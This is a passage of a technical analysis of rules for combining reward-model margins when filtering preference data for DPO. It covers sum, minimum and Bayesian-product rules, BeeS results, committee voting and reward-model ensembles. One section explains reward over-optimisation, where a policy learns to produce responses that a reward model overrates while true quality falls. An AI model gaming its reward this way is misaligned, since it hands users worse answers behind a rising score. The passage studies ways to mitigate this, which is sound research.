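| Sum or mean | $\sum_k w_k z_k$ | Weights $w_k$ |
| Minimum | $\min_k z_k$ | Scale only |
| Mean minus spread | $\bar z - \lambda s$ | Penalty $\lambda$ |
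| Unanimity | $m_k > \tau_k$ for every signal | Thresholds $\tau_k$ |
| Majority vote | $m_k > \tau_k$ for more than half the signals | Thresholds $\tau_k$ |
| Intersection of bands | $a_k \le m_k \le b_k$ for every signal | Limits $a_k$, $b_k$ |
| Bayesian product | $\dfrac{\prod_k p_k}{\prod_k p_k + \prod_k (1-p_k)}$ | The mapping from $m_k$ to $p_k$ |

Here $\bar z$ is the mean of the pair's margins across signals, and $s$ is their standard deviation, computed with $K$ in the denominator. When every pair has all $K$ margins, the sum and the mean rank pairs identically, and both are averaging rules. The minimum is the simplest conservative rule. It scores each pair by its lowest margin, so larger margins on the other signals cannot raise the score.

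The mean minus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. For two signals, the standard deviation is half the distance between the margins, so the rule equals the mean at $\lambda = 0$ and the minimum at $\lambda = 1$. A pair with margins 16 and 0 scores 8 under the mean, 4 at $\lambda = 0.5$, and 0 under the minimum.

If the penalty $\lambda$ is too large, raising the highest margin can lower the score, because the spread grows faster than the mean. With two signals, this happens when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. With more signals, the threshold can be lower. When one margin is above $K-1$ equal ones, the threshold is $1/\sqrt{K-1}$, which is 0.5 for five signals. A penalty of 1 may seem moderate, but it can then demote a pair because one signal supports its label strongly and the others support it mildly.

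Disagreement between signals can also be the main selection score, without using their mean. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single*, work with labels for separate aspects of quality, which often conflict within a pair. They derive a version of DPO for several preferences at once and select pairs using its "preference divergence" term. A filter on reward margins would need more than a low spread, because two signals that both give a margin of −10 have zero spread but both indicate that the label is wrong.

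The next three rules in the table decide whether to keep each pair but don't rank the pairs. Unanimity keeps a pair only if every margin exceeds its threshold. If the margins share a scale and a single threshold, this is the same as keeping every pair whose smallest margin exceeds that threshold. In practice, unanimity differs from ranking by the minimum because the data determine the retention rate once the thresholds are set. In the invented sign table of the previous section, both margins were positive in 58% of pairs, so unanimity with a threshold of zero would keep 58%. Keeping only 10% would require higher thresholds.

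Majority voting needs at least three signals to differ from unanimity, because a majority of two signals is both. For an odd number of signals with a common threshold, it is equivalent to testing the median margin against that threshold. With three signals and a threshold of zero, a pair passes if any two margins are positive, however small they are and however negative the third is. Margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −30 therefore pass, while −0.1, −0.1 and 30 fail. Majority voting is therefore neither conservative nor averaging in the sense used for the other rules.

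A band adds an upper limit to each margin's threshold. The upper limits can exclude pairs whose margins are extreme because a response is broken, or pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The intersection keeps a pair only if every margin falls within its band, so it is conservative, like unanimity.

The share of pairs inside an intersection depends on how the signals are related. If two unrelated signals each have a band holding half the dataset, about a quarter of the pairs lie in both. If the signals rank the pairs identically and the bands cover the same percentiles, half of them do. To keep 10% of the pairs, each band has to hold about 32% of them with two unrelated signals and about 46% with three. With two unrelated signals, setting each band to 10% would keep only 1% of the pairs.

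Researchers in pattern recognition developed most of these rules for combining classifiers, before preference optimisation existed. Van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues list the mean, maximum, minimum, median, majority vote and product among the standard choices. In *On Combining Classifiers*, Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) showed that many such schemes are special cases of one probabilistic framework. In their experiments, summing the classifiers' probabilities worked best, even though deriving that rule required the most restrictive assumptions.

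A product can do worse than a sum in practice, perhaps because it is very sensitive to errors near 0 and 1, where estimates are least reliable. Suppose three sources give a label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The Bayesian product is 0.90 and the mean is 0.63. If the third source is slightly miscalibrated and gives 0.01, the product falls to 0.45, while the mean falls only to 0.60. However, Kittler and colleagues studied classifiers, so their results don't show whether a conservative or an averaging rule trains the better policy.

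The reason to combine margins is that different scorers make different mistakes. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* starts from this premise and compares several scoring functions that need little compute with a more compute-intensive measure of a pair's value to the model being trained. It finds that each function correlates with the measure but deviates from it in a different way, and combines the functions so that their errors offset one another. Any of the rules above might do this, but they offset different errors. A mean reduces the effect of an error in either direction, while a minimum protects against a margin that is too high but amplifies the effect of one that is too low.

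### The Bayesian product as a sum of log-odds

The Bayesian product follows from Bayes' theorem in odds form. The odds of an event with probability $P$ are $P/(1-P)$. Let $\pi$ be the share of labels in the dataset that are right, so that a label has odds of $\pi/(1-\pi)$ before anyone looks at a margin. Each margin then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio $L_k$, the probability of seeing that margin on a rightly labelled pair divided by the probability of seeing it on a wrongly labelled one. For $K$ margins,

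$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, L_1 L_2 \cdots L_K.$$

This step assumes that the margins are independent given whether the label is right, which may well be false for two reward signals.

The calibrated probability $p_k$ from one signal already contains the prior, because $p_k/(1-p_k) = L_k\,\pi/(1-\pi)$. Solving for $L_k$ and substituting gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\right)^{K-1} \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k}{1-p_k}.$$

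Each of the $K$ single-signal probabilities includes the prior, which should count only once, so the first factor removes the extra copies. Liu and colleagues derive this expression for their views. An earlier version of their method treated the first view differently from the rest, which meant choosing which view came first. The symmetric form removes that choice. They then set the prior to one half because nothing is known in advance about whether two items match. This makes the first factor 1 and leaves the product rule in the table.

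Deng and colleagues apply the rule to their external and implicit margins. They call it DM-MUL in the first version of their paper and BeeS in a later one. They cite *A3S* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) for the formula, which *A3S* uses to estimate whether two clusters of images belong to the same class, taking the product over many pairs of images. Liu and colleagues' use is the closer precedent because its factors come from different sources of evidence about the same pair.

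Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and a prior of one half,

$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \operatorname{logit}(p_1) + \operatorname{logit}(p_2) + \dots + \operatorname{logit}(p_K).$$

Now suppose that each $p_k$ comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, $p_k = \sigma(m_k)$. The logistic function and the logit undo each other, so $\operatorname{logit}(p_k) = m_k$ and

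$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_K.$$

The Bayesian product of logistic probabilities ranks pairs exactly as the sum of their margins does, so it is no stricter than averaging the margins. A pair with margins of 8 and 8 ties with a pair with 16 and 0, and a pair with 30 and −10 ranks above both.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) contains a related theorem about combining the preferences of many people instead of the scores of several models. The theorem assumes the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two responses. Under that model, pooling people's preference probabilities with any rule in a certain family gives the same result as pooling their rewards with the matching rule and then converting to probabilities.

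The logistic case also gives a principled way to choose weights for a sum. If calibration yields $p_k = \sigma(a_k m_k + b_k)$, the log-odds of signal $k$ are $a_k m_k + b_k$. The product rule then ranks pairs by $\sum_k a_k m_k$, because the offsets $b_k$ are the same for every pair. The slope $a_k$ is therefore the signal's weight, and it is larger when the signal's margins sharply separate right labels from wrong ones. With slopes of 0.1 for the external margin and 0.3 for the implicit one, one point of implicit margin counts as much as three points of external margin.

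### Strictness and the linear projection

Deng and colleagues describe DM-ADD as lenient, because a high margin from either source makes a pair valuable. They describe the product rule as strict, on the ground that a pair should have low priority if either margin is low. Since the product of logistic probabilities is only a sum in disguise, any strictness must come from the clipped linear projection. For a margin between the clips, the projection gives odds of

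$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{m - M_1}{M_2 - m}.$$

The log-odds now rise nonlinearly with the margin. They rise most slowly halfway between the two clips and more steeply towards each clip, approaching minus infinity at the lower one and plus infinity at the upper one.

The lower clip is −2 for both signals. Deng and colleagues require the upper clip to meet at least one of two conditions. Either fewer than 30 pairs have margins between the clip and the maximum, or the number of such pairs is smaller than the distance from the clip to the maximum. Any value close enough to the maximum meets the first condition, so they presumably mean the lowest value that qualifies. For instance, if the largest margin is 60 and 25 pairs have margins above 38, then 38 meets the first condition.

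With clips at −2 and 38, the range is 40 points wide. A margin of 8 projects to 10/40 = 0.25, so a pair with margins of 8 and 8 scores

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.25}{0.25 \times 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.75} = 0.10.$$

Margins of 16 and 0 project to 0.45 and 0.05, which combine to 0.04. The balanced pair has the same sum but scores higher, as expected of a strict rule. At larger margins, the unbalanced pair scores higher. Margins of 36 and 20 give 0.96, while 28 and 28 give 0.90. The next table ranks these pairs, and three others on which the signals disagree, under each rule. All scores are calculated directly, and "1" marks the best rank.

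| Margins | Sum | Rank | Minimum | Rank | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 28 | 56 | 1= | 28 | 1 | 0.90 | 3 |
| 36 and 20 | 56 | 1= | 20 | 2 | 0.96 | 2 |
| 40 and −1 | 39 | 3 | −1 | 5= | 1.00 | 1 |
| 36 and −1 | 35 | 4 | −1 | 5= | 0.33 | 4 |
| 30 and −3 | 27 | 5 | −3 | 7 | 0.00 | 7 |
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 6= | 8 | 3 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 16 and 0 | 16 | 6= | 0 | 4 | 0.04 | 6 |

The product rule ranks the pair with margins of 40 and −1 first, although the negative margin is mild evidence against its label. The margin of 40 exceeds the upper clip and projects to 1, so $1-p$ is zero, the second term of the denominator vanishes, and the score is 1 for any other margin above −2. A margin of −2 or less reduces the score to zero, which is why the pair with 30 and −3 comes last. The minimum ranks the pair with 40 and −1 near the bottom.

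The switch from favouring balance to favouring imbalance happens at a definite point. Measure each margin from the lower clip, call the range $W = M_2 - M_1$, and let two margins have an average of $a$ and lie a distance $d$ on either side of it. The combined odds are

$$\frac{(a+d)(a-d)}{(W-a-d)(W-a+d)} = \frac{a^2 - d^2}{(W-a)^2 - d^2}.$$

If $a$ is less than half of $W$, the numerator of the odds is smaller than the denominator, and subtracting the same $d^2$ from both lowers the odds. Imbalance therefore lowers the pair's score. It raises the score if $a$ is more than half of $W$. At exactly half, the odds are 1 for every $d$. With clips at −2 and 38, this happens at an average margin of 18, where the combined score is 0.5.

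Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, prove that with two classes and two classifiers, the arithmetic and geometric means of the probabilities lead to the same decision. This is because $p_1 p_2$ exceeds $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ exactly when $p_1 + p_2$ exceeds 1. A preference filter that kept every pair with a product above 0.5 would therefore select the same pairs as one that added the clipped margins and kept every sum above 36. The two rules differ only at other cut-offs, and a filter that keeps a fixed share of the dataset will usually have another cut-off.

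The reversal has a limited effect because the selection depends only on the boundary between the last pair kept and the first dropped. If the combined score at that boundary is below 0.5, the rule favours balance there, and the pairs for which it favours imbalance are all kept anyway. Reward margins cluster around zero and the upper clip lies near the maximum, so a filter that keeps a tenth of the pairs probably has a cut-off below 0.5. A filter that keeps only the top 1% might not. The score of the last pair kept shows which side of 0.5 the cut-off is on.

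Even below 0.5, the product is much less strict than the minimum. For a cut-off at the score of a pair whose margins are both 8, the next table gives the lowest second margin that qualifies under each rule when the first margin is above 8.

| First margin | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 30 | −14.0 | −0.9 | 8.0 |
| 36 | −20.0 | −1.8 | 8.0 |

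A large first margin can make up for almost any second margin down to −2, the lower clip, but a second margin below that vetoes the pair. The rule is therefore strict when one margin is clearly negative, but not when it is near zero. For example, a pair with margins of 36 and −1 beats a pair with 8 and 8.

The lower clip controls how strict the rule is. When both margins are far below the upper clip, the denominators in the odds hardly change from pair to pair, so the rule ranks pairs roughly by the product $(m_1 + 2)(m_2 + 2)$. This product is 100 for margins of 8 and 8, and 36 for margins of 16 and 0. Moving the lower clip from −2 to −10 changes the products to 324 and 260, and the exact scores to 0.26 and 0.24, so the rule behaves much more like a sum.

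The same setting is also not equally strict for both signals, because a margin of −2 may be common for one and rare for the other. Deng and colleagues leave $\beta$ out of the implicit reward. If it is included with $\beta = 0.1$, a clip of −2 corresponds to −20 on their scale, and the veto will hardly ever apply. Checking what share of each signal's margins falls below the clip would reveal both problems.

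Deng and colleagues write that their approach limits the harm from outliers with unusually high margins, but it does so only when the other margin is low enough for the veto. If the other margin is −1.9 or higher, the outlier goes to the top of the ranking. The first condition on the upper clip keeps the number of such pairs below 30 per signal, so with two signals they are at most about 1% of a selection of 6,000. That share is tolerable, and a few dozen pairs are quick to read or drop.

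The score is also undefined when one margin is at or above the upper clip and the other is at or below −2, because both terms of the denominator are then zero. Common numerical libraries put undefined values last in an ascending sort, so a script that takes the last 6,000 pairs would select these pairs, on which the signals disagree most. Limiting the projected values to between 0.01 and 0.99 avoids this and makes the score exactly 0.5 when the two signals take opposite limits. Rejecting such pairs outright fits a conservative rule better.

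### Correcting for the share of right labels

A prior of one half makes sense for two images when nothing is known about them, but for preference pairs it would mean that half the labels in the dataset are reversed. That is far more than would be expected from the agreement figures for human and automatic labels. If the single-signal probabilities are calibrated on the dataset, each already reflects the dataset's share of correct labels, so multiplying them without a correction counts that share once for every signal.

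Suppose 70% of the labels in a dataset are right, and two signals each give a probability of 0.8 that a particular pair's label is right. Each signal's odds are 4, and their product is 16, which corresponds to a probability of 0.94. The prior odds are $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$. Dividing 16 by 2.33 gives 6.86, so the corrected probability is 0.87. With three signals at 0.8, the product is divided by the prior odds twice, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.92.

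The size of the correction depends on how far each signal moves the probability from the prior. Two signals at 0.8 combine to 0.8 if the prior is also 0.8, because neither adds any information. If 90% of the dataset's labels are correct, the same two signals combine to 0.64, because each is below the prior and so counts as mild evidence against the label. The uncorrected formula gives 0.94 in both cases.

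In log-odds, the correction subtracts $(K-1)\operatorname{logit}(\pi)$ from every pair's score. When all pairs have the same number of signals, this amount is the same for each pair, so the ranking doesn't change. The prior then has no effect on a filter that keeps the top 10% of pairs, but it can change which pairs pass a fixed probability threshold. At a threshold of 0.9 and a prior of 0.7, the pair with two signals at 0.8 passes under the uncorrected formula but fails under the corrected one.

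The prior also affects the ranking when some pairs lack a signal, for example because a response is too long for the external reward model. Liu and colleagues' formula leaves out the missing signal's factor and lowers the power of the prior term by one. Suppose one pair has a single signal at 0.85 and another has two signals at 0.75, again with a prior of 0.7. The uncorrected product gives the second pair a score of 0.90 and ranks it first. Its corrected score is 0.79, so the pair with one signal ranks higher.

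None of this fixes the clipped linear projection, whose values are not calibrated to the share of labels that are correct. Dividing out a prior would therefore not turn the combined score into a probability. Keeping every pair whose label is at least 90% likely to be correct requires calibrating each signal on checked pairs first. With the projection, the combined score can only be used to rank pairs and keep a chosen fraction of them.

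## Conservative rules against averaging: the measured results

Deng and colleagues compared an averaging rule with a stricter one in the first version of their paper (February 2025). They chose training pairs from the same external and implicit margins, once by the raw sum (DM-ADD) and once by the clipped product (DM-MUL, later BeeS). The product won easily on one dataset, but the other published gaps are too small to show which rule is better. They did not test a minimum rule or a unanimity rule, so the product is the strictest rule in their comparison. Under it, a single margin can rule out a pair only when that margin is at or below −2.

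### The sum against the product

In the smaller experiment, each rule selected 2,000 pairs for a 3B model. The published version of the paper omits the sum rule and reports different win rates for the product rule on two datasets, so the table lists the product rule twice. All figures are percentages.

| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| External margin alone | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
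| Implicit margin alone | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Sum, first version | 63.75 | 85.25 | 91.55 |
| Product, first version | 83.25 | 87.25 | 90.68 |
| Product, published version | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Full dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

In the first version, the product won 78 more of the 400 TL;DR comparisons than the sum did. It won 8 more of the 400 on HH and 7 fewer of the 805 on UltraFeedback.

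The standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for a win rate of 85% on 400 prompts, and about 1.6 points for a win rate of 30% on the 805 AlpacaEval questions. The gap between two win rates includes the error in both, so it is about 1.4 times as uncertain as either. The next table applies this to the first version's results. Its last two rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for larger models trained on a tenth of the pairs.

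| Test | Sum | Product | Product minus sum | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 3B model | 63.75 | 83.25 | +19.5 | 3.0 |
| HH, 3B model | 85.25 | 87.25 | +2.0 | 2.4 |
| UltraFeedback, 3B model | 91.55 | 90.68 | −0.9 | 1.4 |
| UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.75 | 28.30 | −1.5 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.67 | 26.04 | +2.4 | 2.2 |

Only the TL;DR gap is clearly larger than its error. The Llama row is the only one of the four Llama-3-8B settings where the sum did better than the product. The product won six of the eight comparisons overall, but if each rule were equally likely to win each comparison, the product would win six or more about 14% of the time.

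These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because policies that answer the same prompts tend to win and lose on the same ones. If results were independent, two policies with the HH win rates would get different verdicts on about 95 of the 400 prompts. If the true number were half that, the standard error would fall from 2.4 to 1.7 points, and a gap of 2.0 points would still be inconclusive.

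These errors leave out a second kind of noise, which comes from the random seed and the order of the data in training. Deng and colleagues did not repeat their experiments, on the ground that such experiments are costly and "relatively robust". The changes between the two versions of their paper give some reason to doubt that robustness. The product's win rate on HH rose by three points, with the same number of pairs and test prompts. On UltraFeedback it rose by one point, enough to overtake the sum by a single question. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback it rose from 28.30 to 30.03, which also overtakes the sum. With the newer figures for the product, the sum loses both of the comparisons it had won, but the published version has no new figures for the sum.

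Repeated runs would show how much of this is noise. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) compares filters for DPO, including one that removes the pairs with the lowest implicit margins. It trains five models per method and uses the same random seeds and data order across methods, so a paired test can separate the effect of a filter from ordinary variation between runs.

### The product's lead on TL;DR

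The TL;DR gap is more than six standard errors, too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. The product also far outperformed each of the two signals it combines, although one of them, the implicit margin, had done worse than random choice when used alone.

A possible explanation is that on TL;DR the negative end of the implicit ranking was a reliable guide, but the positive end was not. The product uses the reliable end, because a clearly negative implicit margin can be enough to reject a pair. The sum also rewards a very high implicit margin, even though that end was unreliable.

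But the sum may have done worse because the two margins were on different scales. Its win rate is close to that of the external margin alone (63.75% against 66.25% on TL;DR, and 85.25% against 82.25% on HH) and far from that of the implicit margin. This is what happens with a raw sum when external margins are much more spread out than implicit ones. The product avoids this by clipping each signal at its own upper limit. If scale was the cause, DM-ADD was close to a one-signal filter, and dividing each margin by its standard deviation before adding might have closed part of the gap.

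Two short training runs, neither of which Deng and colleagues report, could help to decide between these explanations. One would rank pairs by the external margin and delete those with an implicit margin below −2. The other would rank them by a standardised sum. If only the first came close to 83%, the veto would explain the result.

The BeeS paper partly explains the method's performance by how quickly the policy learns from the selected pairs. The training loss falls fastest on these pairs, and the policy's own implicit margin grows fastest. Yet the loss falls about as fast on the pairs with the most negative margins, and training on those pairs left the policy far worse than before on some datasets. A fast fall in the loss suggests that the labels follow a pattern the policy can learn easily, but it may be the wrong pattern.

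### Combined signals against the best single signal

On HH, the implicit margin alone did better than any combination. Its 92.25% is 7.0 points above the sum and 5.0 above the first version's product, with a standard error of about 2.2 points on each gap. In those results, adding the external model made the filter worse under both rules. In the published version, the product is only 2.0 points behind, about one standard error, so it is no longer clear that the external model hurts, but neither version shows that it helps.

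A conservative rule can do poorly here because the external margins carried little information about the HH labels. A veto from an uninformative signal rejects good pairs as readily as bad ones, so to reach 2,000 pairs, the filter must accept pairs that rank lower on the informative signal.

On UltraFeedback, the two single signals and the two combinations score within two points of one another. The test leaves little room for differences because each of these policies beats the old text-davinci-003 answers about nine times in ten. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses stronger answers for comparison. The next table gives the published results for Llama-3-8B after training on 6,000 pairs, with the length-controlled win rate first and the raw win rate second. "Base" is a pretrained model that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on instruction data, and "Instruct" is Meta's own chat version.

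| Dataset and model | Before DPO | Random pairs | External margin | Implicit margin | BeeS (product) | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Base | 9.61 / 6.69 | 12.33 / 10.96 | 16.61 / 14.81 | 19.33 / 17.80 | 19.53 / 19.09 | 17.32 / 15.30 |
| UltraFeedback, Instruct | 22.92 / 22.57 | 22.74 / 24.59 | 26.28 / 25.24 | 29.71 / 29.44 | 30.03 / 30.46 | 28.64 / 26.54 |
| Llama-UltraFeedback, Base | 9.61 / 6.69 | 11.58 / 9.51 | 21.11 / 18.63 | 18.88 / 16.25 | 21.67 / 20.01 | 19.92 / 16.45 |
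| Llama-UltraFeedback, Instruct | 22.92 / 22.57 | 31.51 / 31.92 | 35.10 / 34.80 | 33.71 / 32.92 | 36.36 / 36.47 | 32.31 / 32.44 |

BeeS has the highest figures in every row, but its lead over the better single signal is only 0.2 to 1.3 points length-controlled and 1.0 to 1.7 points raw, with a standard error of about 2 points on each gap. Leading in all four settings is mild evidence of a small advantage, especially because the better of two noisy results tends to be an overestimate, which makes it harder to beat. However, the first version's 28.30 for the Instruct model on UltraFeedback would put BeeS below the implicit margin alone.

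The better single signal changes with the dataset. The implicit margin does better on the original UltraFeedback, and the external margin does better on the version with responses from a Llama model. Picking the wrong signal in advance could lose up to about 3.4 points on these two datasets, though these gaps are also within two standard errors. On TL;DR, the loss is much larger, at 35.5 points. Combining signals looks more useful for avoiding the worse signal than for beating the better one, which it clearly did only on TL;DR.

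### Combined signals against all the pairs and random pairs

Training on the 2,000 pairs selected by the product beat training on the full dataset by 46.5 points on TL;DR and by about 10 on UltraFeedback, both far outside sampling error. On HH, the full dataset was ahead of the published product by 1.75 points and of the earlier one by 4.75, so the filter at best matched the full dataset there, using 2.3% of its pairs.

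Part of the gain on TL;DR comes from training on fewer pairs, regardless of which ones the filter chose. Training on 2,000 random pairs gave 46.50%, almost ten points more than training on all 92,858. The longer run hurt the policy, perhaps through overtraining, and any small subset avoids this. Random pairs are therefore the fairer baseline for a combination rule. In the first version's results, the product beats random pairs by 36.8 points on TL;DR, 3.0 on HH and 7.8 on UltraFeedback, and the sum beats them by 17.3, 1.0 and 8.7. With the published figures, the product's gain on HH becomes 6.0 points, about two and a half standard errors.

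For Llama-3-8B, BeeS beats the full dataset by 3.6 to 4.0 points in raw win rate in all four settings. Each gap is about two standard errors or slightly less, but consistent gains across the settings are more convincing than a gain in any one of them. Deng and colleagues summarise the advantage as around 4%, which fits the raw figures. The length-controlled gains range from 1.4 to 4.1 points.

The results for other models vary more. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, BeeS raised the length-controlled win rate from 18.00% with the full dataset to 26.04%, but the raw rate only from 18.77% to 20.53%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from shorter answers, which the length correction favours. The sum reached 23.67%, also well above the full-dataset result, so both rules helped. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, BeeS raised the length-controlled rate by 6.5 points and the raw rate by 5.5. For the 14B version,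 the gains were 0.2 and 2.9 points, both within about one standard error. The larger model did about as well on a tenth of the data as on the full dataset, which saves computation without clearly improving the policy.

### Votes and averages across several reward models

Deng and colleagues had only two signals, so they could not test voting. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data, some of which use a committee of six external reward models. Each model votes against a pair if it gives the rejected response the higher score. VoteAll removes a pair when all six models vote against it, and VoteMaj when at least four do. Another method, RwGap, averages the margins of eight models trained on the dataset itself with different random seeds. It then removes the 10–40% of pairs with the lowest averages, and Yeh and Li report the removal rate that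 worked best.

Despite its name, VoteAll is the more lenient of the two votes. It removes a pair only if all six models vote against it, so one approval, meaning one positive margin, is enough to keep the pair. VoteMaj needs three approvals. The benchmark has no conservative rule that rejects a pair after a single vote against it, so it can show whether a moderate vote beats a very lenient one, but not whether a strict one would do better still.

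The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. The first figure is the percentage of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o judged the policy's answer at least as good as the answer from a policy trained on uncleaned data. The second is the average score from a reward model outside the committee.

| Filter | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 6.00 | – / 4.11 | – / 6.32 | – / 6.51 |
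| VoteAll | 61.5 / 6.28 | 63.0 / 4.05 | 52.5 / 3.27 | 52.0 / 5.21 |
| VoteMaj | 70.5 / 7.29 | 65.0 / 4.25 | 77.0 / 8.48 | 75.0 / 6.83 |
| RwGap | 68.0 / 6.33 | 68.0 / 3.89 | 66.5 / 6.48 | 63.5 / 6.53 |

The percentages count ties in the cleaned policy's favour, so two equally good policies would score above 50%. On UltraFeedback, for example, RwGap reaches 68% even though its average reward is lower than the uncleaned policy's. With 200 prompts, the difference between two of these percentages has a standard error of nearly 5 points. VoteMaj's lead over VoteAll is far larger than this standard error on PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, borderline on HH and negligible on UltraFeedback. VoteMaj has the highest average reward on all four datasets.

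The PKU-SafeRLHF result is hard to attribute to label noise. Every pair that VoteAll removes has six votes against it, so VoteMaj removes it too. Yet VoteAll cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while VoteMaj, which also removes other disputed pairs, raised it to 8.48. If the six models were right about the worst labels, VoteAll should have helped at least a little. Two other reward models rank the policies in the same order, which makes an error by one scorer unlikely. But all three scored the same trained policies, so an unusual training run could still explain the result, as could some effect of the filter on the mix of prompts. The filter also affects training twice in this benchmark, because Yeh and Li fine-tune the model on the chosen responses of the cleaned data before applying DPO.

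Yeh and Li repeated the Llama-3-8B experiment with seven other preference optimisation algorithms. Across these and DPO, VoteMaj raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. They also trained four other base models with DPO. Across all five models, VoteMaj raised the reward in all ten cases on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, which include prompts about harm. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, which cover general instructions, it raised the reward in only five of ten cases, depending on the model.

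The benchmark's closest comparison between voting and averaging is VoteMaj against RwGap. VoteMaj has the higher average reward on every dataset, even though RwGap's result could be chosen from four removal rates. But VoteMaj also uses six separately developed reward models, most of them large, while RwGap's eight models differ only by random seed. Yeh and Li describe these eight as DPO models when they report compute use, so the margins appear to be implicit. All eight were trained on the labels they were later used to check, and may share the same mistakes. The comparison favours varied signals over near-copies, but it does not show whether averaging the margins of VoteMaj's six models would have worked as well as counting their votes.

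Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than swapping their labels. With VoteMaj on PKU-SafeRLHF, removal gave an average reward of 8.48 and swapping gave 3.18. If most of the suspect pairs had been labelled the wrong way round, swapping should have helped. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that VoteMaj had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests to describe products without any product data. Responses to these prompts were often generic or made up. Some of VoteMaj's benefit may therefore come from removing poor prompts as well as wrong labels.

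### A single reward model and small reductions in label error

A committee also needs to outperform the simplest filter, which removes every pair whose label disagrees with the scores of one external reward model. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B models with DPO on several open datasets, with and without this filter. The filter improved results on almost all benchmarks. They did not compare the filter with a combination of signals, so it is unclear how much a second or sixth model would have added.

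Combining signals better may reduce label errors without visibly changing the policy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared majority voting by LLM judges with CorrFilter, which accounts for correlated errors between judges. Both filters kept the same share of pairs. The proportion of wrong labels differed by 4.4 percentage points, but the trained policies did not differ measurably in how accurately they ranked responses. Their average reward margins differed by only 0.008 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.013).

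In a second experiment, the researchers controlled the share of wrong labels directly. At 20% or more, the policies' margins fell clearly, but the changes in accuracy were still within sampling error. The researchers did not determine whether larger policies or other datasets would behave the same way. If these results carry over to win rates, the near-ties between the sum and the product are unsurprising, because the rules may have kept slightly different shares of wrong labels without visible effect. The TL;DR gap would then need a bigger cause, such as a large difference in label errors or in the kind of summaries each rule selected.

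### Reward model ensembles as a training objective

The argument for conservative rules comes from RLHF and predates their use in filtering. A policy trained against one reward model can learn to produce responses that the model overrates, so its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. One remedy is to train against an ensemble of reward models, using a rule to combine their scores into one.

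*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining reward models' scores: the mean score, the worst score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance between the models. A larger reward model stood in for human judgement. When the policy's answer was the highest-scoring of many samples, the two conservative rules almost eliminated over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and they prevented it when combined with a small penalty for drift from the reference model.

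Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, and better still when their members came from separate pretraining runs instead of differing only in fine-tuning. But even those ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all the members shared. Taking the minimum score does not protect against such errors, because every score is too high.

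Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) brought the idea closer to DPO in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They trained the policy so that its implicit margins matched those of a reward model. A pessimistic version used a family of reward models, in the hope that at least one was a reasonable guide. This made the policy more robust when the preference data were biased.

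These results carry over only partly to filtering. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new responses and moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, so errors that were rare at the start can become common. A filter works with existing responses, which do not change in reaction to it. It also compares two responses to the same prompt, so an error that raises both scores equally cancels out of the margin, whereas it would remain in the score of a single response.

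A filter somewhat favours overrated pairs, and more so when it keeps fewer pairs. Suppose each margin is the sum of a true value and an independent error, both normally distributed with the same spread. The average error in the label's favour is then about 0.6 standard deviations among the top half of pairs by margin, 1.2 among the top tenth and 1.7 among the top 2%. Protection against overrated pairs therefore matters more for a filter that keeps 2,000 pairs out of 90,000 than for one that removes only the worst fifth.

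When a conservative rule scores a good answer too low in reinforcement learning, it discourages the policy from giving that answer. In filtering, a margin that is too low removes only one pair from a dataset that may contain thousands of similar ones. This is an argument for stricter rules in filtering, as long as the rejected pairs are not concentrated in one kind of prompt. The ensemble results apply most directly when the policy generates several responses and a reward model picks the best one as the chosen response, because Coste and colleagues studied the same best-of-many selection.

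## When combining signals reduces label noise

A second signal is worth adding if it catches wrong labels that the first missed. Whether it does depends on how accurate the signals are and whether they mislabel the same pairs.

### How random errors weaken training

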